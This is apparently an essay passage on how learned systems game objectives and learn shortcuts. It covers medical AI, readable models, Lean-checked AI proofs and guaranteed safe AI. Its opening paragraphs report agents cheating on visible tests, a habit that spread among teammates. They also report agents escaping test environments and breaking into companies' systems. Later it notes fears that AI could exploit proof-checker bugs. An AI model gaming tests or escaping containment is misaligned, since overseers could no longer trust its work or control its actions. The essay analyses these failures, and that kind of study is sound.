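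Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. A model's measured cheating rate therefore describes its behaviour under particular conditions, and a team of agents may behave much worse than one agent working alone.

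Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments in 2026 and broke into real companies' systems.

### Whether the objective is to blame

One could object that most of these cases are faults in the objective, which learning only exposed. OpenAI rewarded points when it wanted the system to race, and the tests for the sorting program accepted an empty list. A program written by hand can also meet a bad specification, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by correcting the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

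This is right about where the mistake was, but a programmer who had to write out the steps for circling in a lagoon would almost certainly have noticed that the boat wouldn't finish the race. OpenAI supplied only the score and discovered only after training that the boat was circling in the lagoon.

Written programs contain faults that their authors don't know about. Lehman and colleagues describe a learned player of the old arcade game Q\*bert that found a bug in the game. A certain sequence of moves made the platforms blink and rapidly added points, which raised the best score by such a program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game had not heard of the bug, though they had worked on a different version. People had played Q\*bert for decades without drawing attention to it. A search that keeps whatever scores highest needs to find such a fault only once to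 keep exploiting it.

Correcting the objective also has limits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examines when raising one score can lower another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat can crash, finish slowly or finish fast. The designers value these results at 0, 9 and 10, but the score gives them 0, 5 and 10. The score ranks the three results correctly, but a reckless boat that finishes fast 60 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise gets an average score of 6, which beats the slow boat's 5. Its average value to the designers is also 6, which is less than the slow boat's 9. When an agent can mix behaviours at random in this way, a score that is not constant can avoid the problem completely only if it is equivalent to what the designers want. The result does not show how bad the mismatch will be in practice, and a score can be safe if the agent has only a limited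 set of behaviours.

In other cases the objective was sound but the training examples were flawed. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that were rewarded for eating food and avoiding poison, and had to learn which objects were which. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, so the best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. The experimenters solved the problem by randomising the order. Medical models have also learned shortcuts of this kind.

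KataGo is the hardest case for the objection because its training rewarded winning at Go, which is what its users want, and it still lost to a strategy that amateurs can stop. Wang and colleagues could write a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early because they could say exactly what it should not do. For rings of stones, its developer trained it on examples so that it would learn the rule itself, but it learned to handle only those examples and not rings in general.

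## Hidden faults in learned systems used on people

KataGo has a blind spot that makes it lose games of Go. A similar fault in a hospital's software could harm patients, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal it.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the project decided not to use them on patients because of something a different system had learned.

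### Asthma and pneumonia

The other system learned if-then rules from patients' records. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the records had in fact died less often than the others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

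Testing the system on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the fault. The asthma patients among them had also received intensive care, so rating them as low-risk would have improved the test score. Doctors needed to know what would happen to patients without the care they got, which the records did not show.

Nobody found the asthma pattern inside the networks. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned it. This is very likely, since a simpler statistical model had learned it and the networks fitted the data better. The researchers knew of several possible repairs, such as retraining without asthma patients or deleting asthma from the records, though deleting it might not have been enough because the records also noted wheezing. They rejected the networks mainly because the networks might have other faults that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant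 women had also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home.

The project instead chose logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the spam filter's into a probability. This model also treated asthma as protective, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

### What the readable model showed

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible model that people could still read. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient:

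total = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Training sets the shape of each f, which doctors can view as a graph. A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent, and a fact that adds 1 to that total raises the risk to about 23 per cent. The model also has ten terms that each depend on two facts together, such as age and cancer.

The researchers trained this model on 9,847 patients, with 46 facts about each, and it learned the same asthma pattern. They could remove the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had not recognised either of these problems, so they had been right to worry about unknown faults.

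A network has no separate graph for asthma. Its first layer mixes asthma with every other fact, and the effect on the prediction can differ from patient to patient. Someone could change the asthma entry and see how the output changed, but they would first have to suspect asthma. A doctor can come across the problem while looking through the readable model's graphs. *GAM Changer* (2021) gives another example from the same data, in which the predicted risk fell after the age of 100. It reports that two less readable kinds of model had also learned this pattern, but that it was harder to detect in them.

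Finding a fault does not settle how to fix it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes removing the asthma effect as a conservative edit, because asthma arguably ought to raise the predicted risk but it is hard to tell from the records by how much. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests recording how aggressively doctors treated each patient and retraining the model with that information. Asthma would then probably raise the predicted risk.

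Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the graphs as evidence of causes, because they show correlations and can change when someone adds or removes a fact. Doctors noticed the asthma effect because it contradicted what they knew. They would probably have missed a false pattern that looked medically plausible.

### Chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. The X-rays of infected patients came from a public collection of 408 images, taken mostly from scientific papers and websites, while those of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources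 would therefore also separate infected from uninfected patients. The team assembled another dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training. When the researchers tested each dataset's networks on the other dataset, it fell to 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other, which means the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

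The researchers then made maps of the parts of each image that most affected the result. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the picture or the letters that hospital staff add to show left and right. To test the effect of the letters, they swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. On the uninfected patient's image, the swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

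DeGrave said in a 2021 account from the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis or only for research. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested COVID-Net and two other published models, and all three did much worse on outside data.

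Tests at another hospital reveal many shortcuts but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in front of the machine, and that this difference was partly the same in both datasets. A network could use it to score well at a new hospital without detecting any disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

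More careful data collection helps prevent shortcuts but does not rule them out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the diagnosis in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. One of those three supplied the images of infected patients for DeGrave's Spanish dataset, which still contained shortcuts, probably because the images of uninfected patients came from a different collection.

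Treatment can also be visible in a medical image. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.85 among patients with chest drains and 0.77 among those without. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the network did better on patients whose doctors had often already made the diagnosis. As with asthma, the data recorded treatment as well as illness.

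### Cancer biomarkers in 2026

Laboratories would like to replace some slow and expensive molecular tests with networks that predict a tumour's biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of tissue. Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined such networks in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). Their study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers, according to CLP Magazine.

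Biomarkers often occur together, and the networks learned mixtures of them. Suppose most tumours with mutation A also have mutation B, and only B visibly changes the tissue. A network trained to predict A can score well by detecting B, but it will be wrong about patients who have just one of the two. Dawood and colleagues found that accuracy varied substantially with the status of other biomarkers, which matters when a doctor uses the result to choose a drug.

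In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, project leader Fayyaz Minhas compares these networks to someone who judges a restaurant by the queue outside. The fault is harder to remove than the letters on an X-ray because the correlation comes from the biology of the disease. Cropping the images or collecting them all in one hospital would not remove it.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

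In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that decisions with serious consequences for people should use models that are readable from the start. Developers often train a model that nobody can follow, known as a black box, and then build a simpler model to explain it. Rudin pointed out that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the black box, since otherwise it could replace it. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the person receiving one can't tell whether it is wrong. MYCIN avoided this problem because it printed the rules it had used.

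Maps of the image regions that matter to a model's decision also leave a lot out. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost identical. So DeGrave's team had good reason to follow up their maps by altering the images.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS, using records from Broward County in Florida, produced a list of three rules with similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

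- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

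The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. As Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. So the example shows that a secret formula was no more accurate than a public one. A formula is also easier for a short list of rules to match when nobody can predict the outcome well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, roughly the same as volunteers with no training in criminal justice.

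There is stronger evidence from tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning such as age or income. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable model, which won a prize, and she reports that the readable models were no less accurate than the black boxes. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of learning method changed performance by 1 per cent at most. Being able to read the results helped more, because it helped the team find mistakes in the data.

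Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, just as two spam filters fitted the same three messages. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably readable. The argument is plausible for tabular data, but it is not a proof, and finding the readable model may take a lot of computation.

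### How much accuracy readability costs

Caruana and colleagues tested the common assumption that more readable models are less accurate. They used the pneumonia data and a much larger set of records for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC on each dataset.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
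| Graphs for single facts | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Graphs for single facts and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (hard to read) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (hard to read) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they were roughly level with the best readable model. On another pneumonia dataset they had beaten logistic regression by much more, 0.86 to 0.77. Anyone who compared the networks only with logistic regression, the simplest readable model, would have overestimated how much accuracy a readable model loses.

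But the model for returning patients has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the few that mattered most for three patients. A doctor can understand one patient's score this way, but a pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, for example, the network might match its head and throat to those of a sparrow it was trained on. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. One trained on the COVID-19 X-rays might have presented a letter in the corner as its evidence, which would have exposed the shortcut. But ordinary network layers still decide what counts as similar, so a match that depended on contrast or sharpness could look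 reasonable. Making only the last step simple is not enough either. DeGrave and colleagues tried logistic regression on 1,024 measurements that a network had extracted from each X-ray, and it did no better at new hospitals.

Rudin gives no example of a readable model that can hold a conversation, and nobody has built one that comes close to a modern language model. Even OpenAI's small sparse networks, which are only partly readable, needed far more computing than ordinary ones. So readability seems to require little sacrifice when people have chosen meaningful columns for a table, but a great deal when the system has to learn what matters in raw pixels or text.

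### Proposed rules and current law

Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever uses the black box must prove that no such model exists. This would rule out nearly all black boxes, since it is very hard to prove that nobody could build such a model. Rudin's milder alternative, requiring companies to report how well readable models do on the same task, seems much more workable.

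Current law requires less than this. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2018 Rudin thought it unclear whether an explanation under that law had to match what the model did. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The EU's 2024 AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation for certain high-risk uses, and American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. These duties mostly concern decisions about one person, so a company could meet them without discovering a fault that affects a whole group.

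### Trials without an explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring learned systems in medicine to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and later found that they did not help. London concluded that doctors should care more about whether careful tests have shown a system to be accurate and beneficial than about whether anyone can explain it.

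The best example so far is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Its full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and later excluded 19. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped radiologists spot cancers. Two radiologists read every scan in the comparison group.

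| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates that correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance, and radiologists had less reading to do.

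The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure whether earlier detection saved lives.

The trial avoids the problem in the pneumonia records because it assigned women to AI at random, so differences in their previous care should balance out. If the AI relied on shortcuts, the trial's figures already include any damage they did to the results. For a health service deciding whether to use this system on similar women, the trial is better evidence than an explanation of how the system works.

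The AI could still harm a small group of women with little effect on the average result. If it performed badly on 1 per cent of women, that would be about 530 women in the AI group, who would normally have about one interval cancer between them. The trial could not detect a doubling or tripling of that number. The medical information service epocrates reports that the gain in detection was consistent across age groups and breast densities, but researchers can only check groups they have thought of and recorded.

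A trial also exposes people to any faults in the system. The pneumonia networks were candidates for a clinical trial, which could have revealed the asthma fault only by sending asthma patients home. Drug developers face the same problem, so they start with laboratory and animal tests. Inspecting a learned system could similarly find some dangers before patients are exposed to them. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so its results do not show how safe the AI would be on its own.

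The comparison with drugs becomes weaker after the trial, because companies update their software while a chemical compound stays the same. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara. The results appeared nearly five years after the first women joined, and they do not automatically apply to a later version or a competitor's product. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that if many companies build on the same large pre-trained model, their products may inherit the same shortcuts.

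Hospitals and patients change too. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* points out that worn sensors, repairs and software updates can alter the images a machine produces. A health service could repeat its checks whenever it changes its scanners or software, and track its results. But interval cancers can take two years to appear, so the service might screen thousands of women with a faulty version before its results showed the fault.

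## Learned systems whose output is checked by proof

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, unlike in cancer screening, people can check an answer completely before they use it, however it was produced. So a learned system can propose answers by a method nobody knows, and a program that follows written rules can accept or reject them.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them down to the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that such proofs usually have too many steps for people to check by hand. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

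Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ x, a = 2 * x) (hb : ∃ y, b = 2 * y) :
    ∃ z, a + b = 2 * z := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by omega⟩
```

Everything before the first "by" is the statement: if a is twice some number x and b is twice some number y, then a + b is twice some number z. The remaining lines are the proof, which takes x and y from the assumptions, sets z to x + y, and uses a routine called omega for the arithmetic.

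Suppose a language model gets only the statement and first tries x * y as z. If a and b are both 2, then x and y are both 1, and twice their product is 2, but a + b is 4. So omega fails, and Lean returns an error. The model uses the error message to try again with x + y. Now omega builds a detailed proof, and Lean passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. If every step follows, the kernel accepts the theorem.

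Nobody has to trust the model, or even the omega tactic, because the proof assistant's kernel checks whatever they produce. A model that makes poor suggestions wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

Google DeepMind used this loop to train AlphaProof, which it announced in 2024. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, treating a proof that Lean accepted like a win at chess. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into many millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. A bad translation did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on it. For that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three and a separate geometry program solved a fourth, for 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof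 needed up to three days for some of its solutions, while students get nine hours.

Unlike OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which could score points without finishing the race, AlphaProof could earn its reward only by proving the statement it was given. That statement might still differ from the one people had in mind.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a wrongly stated theorem. An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ", but this is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement, but no proof of it will ever pass. It is more dangerous to write conditions that accidentally contradict each other, because the statement is then trivially true and a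 worthless proof will pass.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof that an AI system wrote. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact formal statement, without changing a definition? And does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

In practice, the theorem checked by proof may not be the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code turned out to contain a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them.

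Whether proof checkers can be trusted became a more pressing question in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in them. Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a valid proof, though Breitner had not seen this happen except where someone had asked for it. One protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. People still have to trust the computer it runs on and whatever checked that formal proof, but this is much less to trust than a large neural network.

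### What Lean certified in November 2026

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach, and many researchers expected it to be 2. OpenAI's systems proved in October 2026 that it is at most 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4.

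According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the Lean code defines a method as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step, whose outputs must exactly equal the entries of the product. It then proves that the lowest achievable growth exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. The written paper also allows division, and it proves that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upwards. The Lean check covers neither of these additions, although Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

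Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of part of the Lean code, which two checkers accepted. That part concerns how hard it is to test whether all the words in a list are different. The argument for 9/4 depends on this problem.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for complex numbers s with real part above 1 is

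ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s, and its zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½. Mathlib's version is nearly as short: if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. (It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no proper value there, while Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere.)

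On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day by answering Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one stated in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

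The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He reports that the exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. The log covers four more theorems, including the same result for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic model helped with both the proof and its verification. This matters little, because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun.

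### Knowledge that nobody has read

A Lean proof is fully formalised knowledge, since every definition and step is explicit and a machine can apply it. Learned systems now produce such proofs much faster than people can. Hales reports that formalising the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. An Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this completed a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. Line counts overstate what the machines achieve, since the makers of one AI-written proof about spheres in 24 dimensions pruned it from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Ordinary researchers can now use the technique too. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how to verify one's own results with a subscription to a leading AI model.

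Finding new results can also be cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems cost roughly $2,000, in an announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Astra then wrote a Lean proof for each problem.

Certifying a proof does not explain how the model came up with it or how the proof works. The first depends on the model's weights and is as obscure as anything else a language model does. People can inspect the proof itself, but it may be far too long to follow. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, that is about ten years of full-time reading. Alpöge did post an outline, but experts told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*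 that it made no sense to them. One wrote, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." XCON's maintainers had a milder version of this problem, since they could read any rule but could not keep track of them all.

Lean checks only the formal version of a proof, so a readable account of the proof may not match what was checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. A theorem can therefore be certain even if the written argument for it has a gap. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a right answer and plausibly explained that it had carried the one, but it had reached the answer another way.

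De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. This seems to me mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since anyone who needs to know whether the hypothesis is true now knows. But they are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a statement is true, and a 17-million-line proof does not show them which ideas might help with the next problem.

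People can sometimes recover those ideas. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, says that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked the argument after AI proved it. OpenAI's argument for its first 9/4 result showed only that a method must exist. Within a month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had isolated one of the argument's constructions, generalised it, and used it to build an explicit method.

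In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support using AI to formalise mathematics on a large scale, but fear that doing it as fast as possible would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. Mathlib has had more than 700 contributors, and people have reviewed its definitions. A much larger library that nobody had reviewed would be harder to rely on, even if all its proofs were sound, because what a theorem states depends on the definitions it uses.

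### Systems that write programs

A learned system can also express what it finds as a program. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, had a language model write variations on short programs. An ordinary evaluator ran each one and scored its output, and the best programs went back to the model as examples for the next round. AlexNot also searches for short programs, but without a language model to suggest them.

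One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which can be described using the card game Set. Each card has four attributes with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different on every attribute. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no such trio. With eight attributes, the largest known collection had 496 cards. FunSearch wrote a program that built one with 512. Any two cards determine the third card of their trio, so a computer can confirm the result by checking that the third card is missing from the collection for each of the 130,816 pairs.

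In a related problem with 12 coordinates, the researchers noticed that a program treated the coordinates as four groups of three and exploited a symmetry within each group. They told the system to search only for solutions with that symmetry, and it found better ones. No one could say why the language model had written that program, but the researchers could read it and reuse its idea.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve (2025), edited longer programs and found a way to multiply 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, an outsider reports expanding the new formula with algebra software and confirming that it matches the standard product. Google also used AlphaEvolve to write a short rule for assigning work to its data centres, and deployed the rule partly because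 engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, released as open-source software later that year, was designed to get similar results with far fewer trial programs.

Language models now also write a great deal of ordinary software. A person can read and correct a function that calculates a tax bill in the same way whether a model or a colleague wrote it. But reading takes time, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. GenProg's sorting program, for example, passed its tests by returning an empty list. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification, covers every possible input, but it is rare because it takes so much work. In 2009 a team in Australia verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and needed about 20 person-years for around 8,700 lines of code. If models can write most of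 the proof, verification becomes practical for much more software, at least where people can say exactly what the software should do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed checking AI systems themselves in a similar way. They called the approach guaranteed safe AI. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Because the world is uncertain, the proof may give a bound:

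P(system breaks the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

One advantage of this approach is that nobody would have to understand the AI system or trust the system that wrote the proof. AI could also draft the world model and the specification for people to review. The proof could cover a single plan or piece of code, which is usually far easier to analyse than the network that produced it. A monitor could compare the world model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged. The most important advantage is that a proof could cover disasters too rare to appear in any test.

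Researchers have proved useful facts about some small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another plane. They proved, for example, that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another plane is straight ahead and approaching, within stated limits. The specification was easy to write because each input is a physical quantity with a known meaning.

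Compare a network that recognises cats in photographs. A full specification would say which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and nobody can write this down. Researchers usually prove something weaker about one photograph x:

for every x′ whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

This property ensures that small changes to that photograph do not change the network's label. It does not define "cat", so a network that labels the photograph a dog can still pass. Using another trained network to define "cat" would not help much, because the proof would then depend on whatever shortcuts that network had learned.

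"Harm" is much harder to define than "cat" because it depends on people's bodies, wishes and circumstances. The world model is also a problem. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more complete and accurate models of it than anyone can expect to build. A proof covers only the model, so if the model is wrong, a system with a valid proof can still harm people.

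Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this, and they do not require a complete definition of harm. A specification can be conservative, forbidding many harmless actions to exclude the dangerous ones, or it can cover a narrow job such as running a power grid within safe voltages. Developers could also learn a specification from human judgements and make the system allow for the uncertainty in it. Other approaches face the same difficulty, since training a model to be harmless also relies on a notion of harm, usually one that nobody has written out.

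I find the reply convincing for power grids, aircraft and software, where engineers already work with written limits, but much less so for a general assistant that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts. A conservative specification for such an assistant would probably forbid most of what makes it useful, and with a learned specification we would again not know what the system had learned.

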